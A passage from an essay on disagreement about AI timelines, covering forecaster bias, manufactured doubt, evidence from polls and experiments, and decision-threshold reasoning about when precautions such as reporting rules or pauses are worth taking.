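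In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was small and poorly framed. This is evidence against a bias in Anthropic's favor, but it does not rule out a bias towards alarm, because METR also complained that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might already be accelerating research. METR's donors also care about AI risk, and by August it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Better evidence against a bias towards alarm is that METR has published results that made AI look less impressive, including its trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down and its correction that lowered recent time-horizon estimates.

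The best reason to listen to insiders is that they know more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that METR could include three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released. An outsider who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that progress had barely sped up. Anyone who ignored insiders because of their interests would have missed the most recent data.

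Insiders' impressions are less reliable than their records. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. In METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR doubted even this lower estimate.

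Reputation can have a similar effect. *AI 2027* made its forecasters famous for a particular year, so returning to that year could look like an attempt to protect their reputations. But they had moved away from it the previous winter, and a forecaster whose dates have moved in both directions is easier to trust than one whose every update supports their first forecast.

### Manufactured doubt

Some disagreement exists because somebody paid for it. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how American tobacco companies funded research and publicity to make the link between smoking and cancer seem unsettled. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that doubt was the industry's product. A few of the scientists who helped the industry later disputed the evidence on acid rain and global warming. They could prevent public demand for regulation without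 winning the argument, as long as people believed the experts were still divided.

Philosophers have tried to say when dissent of this kind becomes harmful. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner (2015) propose that it does when four conditions hold together:

1. Wrongly rejecting the claim under attack would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research breaks established standards of the field.
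3. The dissenters are unwilling to accept risks to producers, such as unnecessary regulation, and accept greater risks to the public instead.
4. Producers and the public are largely different people.

Research that an oil company commissions to hide a warming trend could meet all four criteria. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object that such criteria are hard to apply without also catching honest critics. Scientists reasonably disagree about which standards a study should meet and which risks are acceptable. If a field could dismiss dissenters as harmful, some people with good objections would keep quiet. De Melo-Martín and Intemann think it is more useful to ask why the public distrusts scientists.

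Biddle and Leuschner's second condition is the hardest to meet for AI timelines. The tobacco companies attacked a large body of consistent evidence with methods that other scientists could recognise as bad. AI forecasting has no comparable body of evidence and few agreed standards, so neither a forecast of AGI in 2027 nor one in 2060 contradicts an established result.

No document like the tobacco memo is publicly known in the debate about timelines. Anthropic's redactions hid evidence, which is a problem, but Anthropic allowed METR to publish a conclusion that invites stricter regulation, and McCandlish agreed with much of it. AI companies would have an obvious motive to encourage doubt if governments started to base rules on forecasts. Warning signs would include companies secretly funding sceptical forecasters, or telling the public that advanced AI was decades away while internally planning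 for it to arrive within a few years.

### Claims that nobody can check

Forecasters are unaccountable if they make no predictions that events could contradict, don't say what would change their minds, and don't return to the subject after a miss. Disagreement between such forecasters can last indefinitely because neither side ever has to admit being wrong.

Christiano's warning in November is partly of this kind. He said there was a "reasonable chance" that, six months later, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The deadline is clear, but a "reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%. If nothing happens by May 2027, nobody will be able to say how wrong he was. The innocent explanation is that he meant to warn his audience, and even a 5% chance would deserve a warning. A sceptic who calls METR's report incomplete without saying what evidence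 would be enough is equally hard to hold to account.

Even when the evidence is poor, forecasters can state their views precisely enough that a reader who disagrees knows what to argue about. Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, a model announced in spring 2026, reported that staff thought the model made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says its author would radically shorten their timelines if the claim were true in a straightforward sense, meaning that Anthropic would consider the AI as valuable as having all its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour.

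Responding properly to a failed forecast also involves asking why it failed. Lifland and colleagues' model gave November's acceleration less than a 4% chance, so a rival model that had given it 20% should gain at least fivefold in credibility relative to theirs. They published possible explanations for the failure, which is more than most forecasters do. But they still draw a forecast from the model's few runs that match METR's estimate. If the model was wrong about how AI speeds up research, its fastest runs may be wrong about what happens next. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the forecast moved later, so it depends a good deal on which facts the runs have to match.

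METR saw no significant bottleneck for the 12 months to autumn 2027. If Anthropic's progress falls back to its old rate in that time without a deliberate slowdown, METR probably missed a bottleneck, and the forecasters who relied on its report will have to explain how they respond.

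## How disagreement affects preparation and when it should

Governments and researchers have to decide how to prepare for advanced AI before forecasters agree on when it will arrive. Many people who see disagreement about AI timelines as a failure fear that officials will hear dates from 2027 to 2050, conclude that nobody knows anything, and delay preparing. Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether visible disagreement weakens support for action, though mainly on environmental questions.

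### Experiments on visible disagreement

In 2014 the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen published *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy*, a survey experiment with about 1,000 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to read about different levels of scientific agreement, then asked about their support for an environmental policy. Even modest dissent lowered support. People who manufacture doubt rely on this effect, since a few dissenting experts may be enough to weaken support for a policy.

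A much larger experiment suggests that correcting the impression of dissent does little to restore support. In *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2024), Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues studied 10,527 people. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This message raised their estimates of the agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, putting the average reader's estimate above those of about 68% of people who had not seen it. But it moved their beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and their worry by 0.05, and it had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that 88% of the scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference.

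The two results are compatible. Most people had already heard a lot about climate change, and the consensus message worked better on those least familiar with it. Dissent may matter more on a subject people are only beginning to form opinions about, which describes AI better than climate change. But AI experts disagree about dates as well as dangers, and neither experiment tested how people respond to a range of dates. Researchers could test this directly by telling one group that experts' median estimates run from 2027 to 2050 and another that they all fall around 2040, then asking both groups whether they support particular measures.

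Opinion polls show that many people want caution even though the experts disagree in public. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* describes a September 2026 poll by Public First for Politico, which surveyed over 2,000 people in each of six Western countries. In each country, 45% to 51% wanted to pause development of more powerful AI, and 31% to 40% wanted development to continue. A poll of Americans that month gave a milder result, which CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarises as support for slowing AI development but not stopping it.

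Polls can't show how much higher support would be if experts agreed, but they suggest that disagreement is only one obstacle to preparation. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44% favored a pause and 40% opposed one, yet almost half thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Expert consensus on a 2030 timeline would not remove that worry, and it might intensify the race.

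### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes faster than researchers can establish its effects. A government that acts early may lock in rules that turn out to be useless or harmful. If it waits for conclusive evidence, society may be unprepared when the harm comes.

In the *Science* article *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025) propose a way to reduce the dilemma. They argue that policy should be guided by evidence and should also help produce it. For example, governments could encourage companies to test models before release, and could protect outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

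In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) are more suspicious of the phrase "evidence-based". They point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by demanding more evidence. They also argue that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and familiar, measurable harms are easier to study than unprecedented ones. They list 15 regulatory goals that would help governments find and study AI's risks.

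The two groups want many of the same things, including more disclosure and more independent research. They differ mainly over how much proof a government should have before it does anything stronger. On AI timelines, Casper and his co-authors have the stronger argument, since nobody can observe the effects of AGI before it exists, and Anthropic's redactions show how much of the indirect evidence a company can withhold. But anyone with a frightening theory can complain that the evidence is lopsided, and that doesn't help a government decide which unproven dangers deserve an expensive response.

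### Which side has to prove its case

A policy that depends on scientific consensus can either permit or forbid an activity while experts disagree. If a government restricts AI only once experts agree that it is dangerous, companies can keep developing it in the meantime. A statement published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, instead calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in", as quoted by The Decoder.

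Hundreds of scientists, politicians, entrepreneurs and artists had signed the statement by the day it came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). According to The Decoder, the computer scientist Stuart Russell saw it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, much as other industries have to show that a product is safe before they sell it, rather than as a ban or moratorium in the usual sense.

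The case for putting the burden on developers is strongest where a mistake would be irreversible, and the signatories list human extinction among the possible outcomes. But the statement doesn't define "broad consensus", so disagreements like the one between Hinton and LeCun could keep the prohibition in force for decades even if the technology had become safe.

The condition concerns safety, so agreement on dates would not satisfy it either. The experts could all settle on 2035 and still disagree about whether anyone could control the resulting AI.

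Both rules also let a determined minority block a decision. A few sceptics can prevent regulation if governments need a consensus to restrict AI, and a few pessimists can prevent development if governments need one to permit it. A government could give weight to both minorities without letting either decide by considering how likely the danger is and what the downsides of each response would be.

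### Two mistakes that uncertainty encourages

Ord's essay for Forethought warns policymakers against two misuses of uncertainty, one of which is picking whichever credible timeline is most convenient. He imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Because experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt, the mayor carries on as if it won't. This doesn't contradict the experts, but it ignores a one-in-five chance of disaster.

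Some American officials came close to this in 2025. In August, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the "doomer" story of a rapid take-off had been wrong. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and effectively disproved. Slower progress was a good reason to move forecasts later, as Kokotajlo did. But *AI 2027* did not predict a take-off until 2027, so a disappointing summer in 2025 could not refute it. The forecasts behind the scenario have since returned to 2027. They may be wrong too, but an official who stopped planning for early dates in 2025 would have lost more than a year of preparation.

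Enthusiasts can make the same mistake by planning only for 2027. In Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, the most likely period for AI's arrival is the next presidential term. Ord points out that someone who planned only for that term would be unprepared if AI arrived sooner or much later.

Ord also describes waiting for the uncertainty to go away as a mistake. He thinks it is very unlikely to go away until transformative AI is upon us, when only rushed and crude responses will be left, so waiting means relying on those. His argument is persuasive for measures that take years to build, but less so for measures a government could adopt in a week, since it might lose little by waiting for better evidence.

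### When a different forecast changes the decision

A precaution is worth taking if its cost is less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. The action threshold is the lowest probability at which this is true:

Action threshold = cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would avert if the event happened

Suppose an intelligence explosion before 2029 would cause a loss of 100 units, and a precaution could avert a fifth of that, or 20. If the precaution costs 1, it is worth taking when the chance of an explosion is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If it costs 6, the threshold is 30%. The table shows the expected gain for two people who put the chance at 20% and 50%, close to Erdil's and Kokotajlo's odds. At 20% and a cost of 1, for example, the gain is 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3.

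| Cost | Action threshold | Expected gain at 20% | Expected gain at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 15% | 1 | 7 |
| 6 | 30% | −2 | 4 |
| 12 | 60% | −8 | −2 |

Both people would take the precautions that cost 1 or 3 and reject the one that costs 12. They disagree only about the one that costs 6, because its threshold lies between their forecasts. Before officials try to settle a dispute about timelines, they should therefore check whether the threshold for the measure they are considering falls within the range of credible forecasts. If it doesn't, they can leave the dispute to the forecasters.

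IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many frameworks for managing risk treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would normally make countermeasures mandatory. In late 2025 researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the experts judged 18 of these risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe on current trends.

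The experts agreed much less about which risks mattered most. Only 26.8% put weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, in their top three. A government could still conclude that most of the risks were above the threshold without knowing which was worst. However, part of the agreement may come from the study's definition of a catastrophe, which included losses of more than $100 billion, a much lower bar than the alternative of a million deaths.

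People can also have thresholds of their own. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports on a survey about AI and national security in which 61% of respondents thought the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Knowing people's thresholds makes their forecasts more useful, because it shows how far each forecast would have to move before that person gave different advice.

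Whether a precaution is worthwhile also depends on its cost, the size of the possible loss and how much of that loss it would avert, and people may disagree more about these than about the probability of the loss. A precaution that costs 1 and would avert 20% of a loss of 100 is worthwhile if the probability exceeds 5%, but that threshold rises to 50% if the precaution would avert only 2%. Two people who both expect AGI in 2030 could therefore reasonably disagree about a reporting law because one of them thinks companies would evade it, and more research on timelines would not resolve their disagreement.

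A policy's drawbacks can depend on the timeline. The AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026 that governments delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028, the delay would postpone its benefits by 12 years but might prevent a disaster. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2050 would expect the delay to postpone none of its benefits, but would see little point in paying for enforcement or restricting ordinary research.

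The weakest part of the method is its estimate of the loss. If human extinction counts as a large enough loss, almost any probability of it, including the 0.12% that the median sceptic gave in Rosenberg and colleagues' project, justifies almost any cost. The product of a small probability and an enormous loss is also very sensitive to errors in either number. Thresholds are most reliable for choosing among cheap and moderately expensive measures, where a rough estimate of the loss is enough.

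### How lead time changes the calculation

A precaution helps only if it is ready in time. Suppose a government is considering founding an agency to test AI systems, and the agency would take three years to become useful. It would be too late if AGI arrived within three years, and the government could safely found it later if AGI were more than ten years away. So the case for starting now depends on the chance that AGI arrives between three and ten years from now.

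| When AGI arrives | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Effect of founding the agency now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 50% | 10% | Too late to help |
| In 3 to 10 years | 30% | 30% | Ready in time |
| After 10 years | 20% | 60% | Could have waited |

The early forecaster's median is three years away and the late forecaster's is more than ten, yet both have the same reason to found the agency now. They would disagree sharply, though, about emergency measures for the next three years. An early date therefore favors quick measures and can weaken the case for slow ones.

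Ord applied this reasoning to his own work. He had thought there wasn't time to write another book about risks to humanity, because a book needs about five years to have a real effect. But he gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book begun now would probably still be in time.

Delay adds less to the expected loss for people who expect AGI later, but it still adds some. Suppose a law takes four years to pass and put into effect. In the earlier lognormal example, where the median is 8 years away, starting now gives a 76% chance of being ready before AGI. Starting in two years lowers that to 61%. If being ready would avert a loss of 20, the delay raises the expected loss by about 2.9. With a median 24 years away and the same sigma of 1, the chance of being ready falls only from 96% to 92%, and the expected loss rises by about 0.9. People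 with either forecast should ask whether what they would learn in those two years is worth the added loss.

### What waiting for information is worth

If people could wait for a clear warning before taking the precaution that costs 6 and averts a loss of 20, they would pay for it only if an explosion was coming. The next table compares waiting with acting immediately. In the last column, waiting reduces the loss that the precaution can avert from 20 to 10.

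| Chance of an explosion | Act now | Wait, with no loss of effect | Wait, with half the effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 7 | 2 |

If the precaution would work just as well later, both people should wait. If waiting would halve its effect, the person at 50% should act now, while the person at 20% should still wait. Both conclusions assume that a clear warning will certainly come in time. If it might not, the person at 50% should wait only if the chance of a timely warning is more than about 57%, even if waiting wouldn't make the precaution less effective.

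The chance of a timely warning may therefore matter as much as the date. It would help if governments decided in advance what evidence would make them act, because once a result exists, people can argue about whether it counts, as they did over METR's November report.

Waiting for a warning is useful only if people can act on it when it comes. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* says the world may need "the option to buy time" but lacks the technical and political tools to slow the leading companies together. More than 1,250 AI researchers signed the letter, according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*.

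People who disagree about a pause can still agree to build those tools. Suppose the tools cost 1, a pause costs 6 more, and a warning would come in time. For the person at 20%, building the tools and pausing only after a warning is worth 0.2 × 14 − 1 = 1.8, while pausing immediately loses 2. For the person at 50%, the same plan is worth 6, while pausing immediately gains 4. Both should prefer to have the option of pausing later. The person at 50% would go back to favoring an immediate pause if a timely warning seemed unlikely.

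A government can often reverse a precaution if it turns out to be unnecessary. If the danger never appears, a reporting rule that expires after three years costs much less than a permanent one. It is harder to judge whether a pause in AI development can be reversed, because a company can restart its computers in a day but may not be able to rebuild a research team that has left or recover a lead over a competitor that kept going.

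### The costs of preparing too early

Legislators who act early may regulate the wrong thing. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by intended use, such as hiring or policing, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use. The law was still under negotiation, so they could add these rules without the slower process of amending a finished law.

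Early action also produces false alarms, even when it is justified. If people take a precaution whenever a danger has a 20% chance, the danger fails to appear four times out of five. In the earlier example, five such precautions cost 5 in total and avert an expected loss of 20, so the policy is worthwhile. But the public may ignore the fifth warning after seeing four false alarms.

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared people would misuse it. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers mocked the original decision, but withholding the model did little harm and could be reversed, so a forecaster who had put the chance of serious misuse at 10% would have had no reason to regret supporting it.

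Forecasters can limit the damage to their credibility by giving the probability with the warning. That protects them with careful readers but probably not with everyone. Ord expects that people who work on catastrophic AI risks may find their ideas discredited, and lose influence when they need it most, if many years pass without the transformation they talked about. He therefore advises them not to say things now that would look foolish if AI arrives late.

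Slowing AI also delays its benefits. The paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* accepts that an explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. A pause would harm people who would have been cured in that time, and a threshold calculation has to include that harm.

People with short timelines are most likely to overlook the downside of not preparing for AI to arrive late. Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to hedge against AI arriving soon, when the world is least prepared. But he suspects that professionals who already work on AI risks may have moved from hedging to betting on an early date.

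If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the world may look very different by then. Nine years before Ord wrote, there were no large language models. He suggests that by 2035 other companies could be leading, China could have built a strong chip industry in response to American export controls, and high unemployment could have changed what voters will accept. Plans that depend on current leaders and companies would then be of little use.

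Slow projects would have time to grow, though. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice. If everyone working on AI risk in 2016 had been sure that AGI would arrive by 2020, nobody would have had a reason to start the field.

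### Agreement on action without agreement on dates

The threshold calculation predicts that people with very different timelines will agree on precautions with small downsides and argue about those with large ones. The joint statement in Asterisk mostly fits this. In it, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test systems during and after training, and that whistleblowers need stronger protection. They also agree that governments should hire people who understand AI, and that current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.

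They even agree that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt one will happen. Both sides want alignment research, but only the *AI 2027* authors think that other ways of controlling AI would eventually fail without it. The statement also doesn't include the kind of delay that the AI Futures Project has since proposed.

Twenty-two people wrote the September paper on intelligence explosions. Hinton and Bengio were among them, and so were one of Anthropic's founders and the top scientists at Microsoft and OpenAI. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that they say an explosion is far from certain. Their case for preparing doesn't require an explosion to be likely.

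The paper describes the evidence as preliminary and mixed. Much of it concerns the returns to research effort, or *r*. An *r* above 1 means that progress would accelerate once AI did all AI research. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, progress would reach ten times its current pace within about a year and a half.

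But there may well be other obstacles to an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as AI models grow, but if they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Long training runs or tasks that are hard to automate might also slow progress.

To address these gaps, the paper first proposes gathering information. It suggests that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI that does research. This data would allow better estimates of *r*. Companies could also report how much AI contributes to their research and any incidents involving AI they use internally. Existing reporting rules either don't cover internal use adequately or don't specify what to measure.

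Reporting is an unusually good precaution for people who disagree about timelines, because it is fairly cheap and would produce evidence about the questions that divide them. But it averts losses only if somebody acts on the reports. The paper therefore also calls on governments to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion and to prepare society for its effects. It argues that governments must prepare these measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, because an explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

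Economists have made a similar argument about jobs. The Decoder reports that the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke signed a statement on preparing for AI's economic effects, alongside senior figures from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 1% to American productivity over ten years, so he very likely signed for reasons other than agreement with the companies' expectations.

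Researchers' views on the right pace of AI development also depend on more than when they expect AGI. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of surveyed researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This matches the October Cybernews poll, in which, according to Playtech, 39.2% wanted slower development, 15.7% a temporary halt and 25.5% the current pace. About 55% therefore wanted to slow down or pause, but only about 47% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within two years. So at least 8% wanted to slow down or pause without expecting AGI that soon, and the true share could be much higher.

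Their reasons varied. The largest group, 37.9%, considered human misuse of AI the greatest risk of the next ten years, while 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power and 20.4% chose misaligned AI. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* concludes that the researchers disagree about both what the threat is and how fast it could arrive. Misuse for cyberattacks doesn't require AGI, so people who worry about it can support restrictions whether or not they expect AGI by 2027.

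People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer the poll. An earlier survey found less support for caution. Tech Brew (2025) reported that about 40% of researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* stresses that only about 3% of researchers raised existential risk, although more worried about controlling future AI.

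In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams defends what he calls responsible scepticism, which still leads to preparation. He accepts that AI is improving quickly and doesn't assume that machines can never match human abilities. But he thinks extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and he doubts that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence and transform the world within a few years.

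Williams knows of no conclusive argument for his doubts, so he says sceptics must accept that their opponents might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. He adds that the best sceptical arguments concern only speed and scale. Even if they succeed, AI will still become more capable and change society, but more slowly and unevenly. A sceptic who makes these arguments therefore has reason to support measures that would be useful whoever is right, such as government expertise or defences against cyberattacks.

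"Might be right" is too vague to determine whether more expensive precautions are justified. With the losses assumed earlier, a responsible sceptic who gives an explosion a 3% chance should reject even the precaution that costs 1, while a sceptic who gives it a 25% chance should accept the precaution that costs 3. Both fit Williams's description, so a government that asked them for advice would need to know their probabilities.
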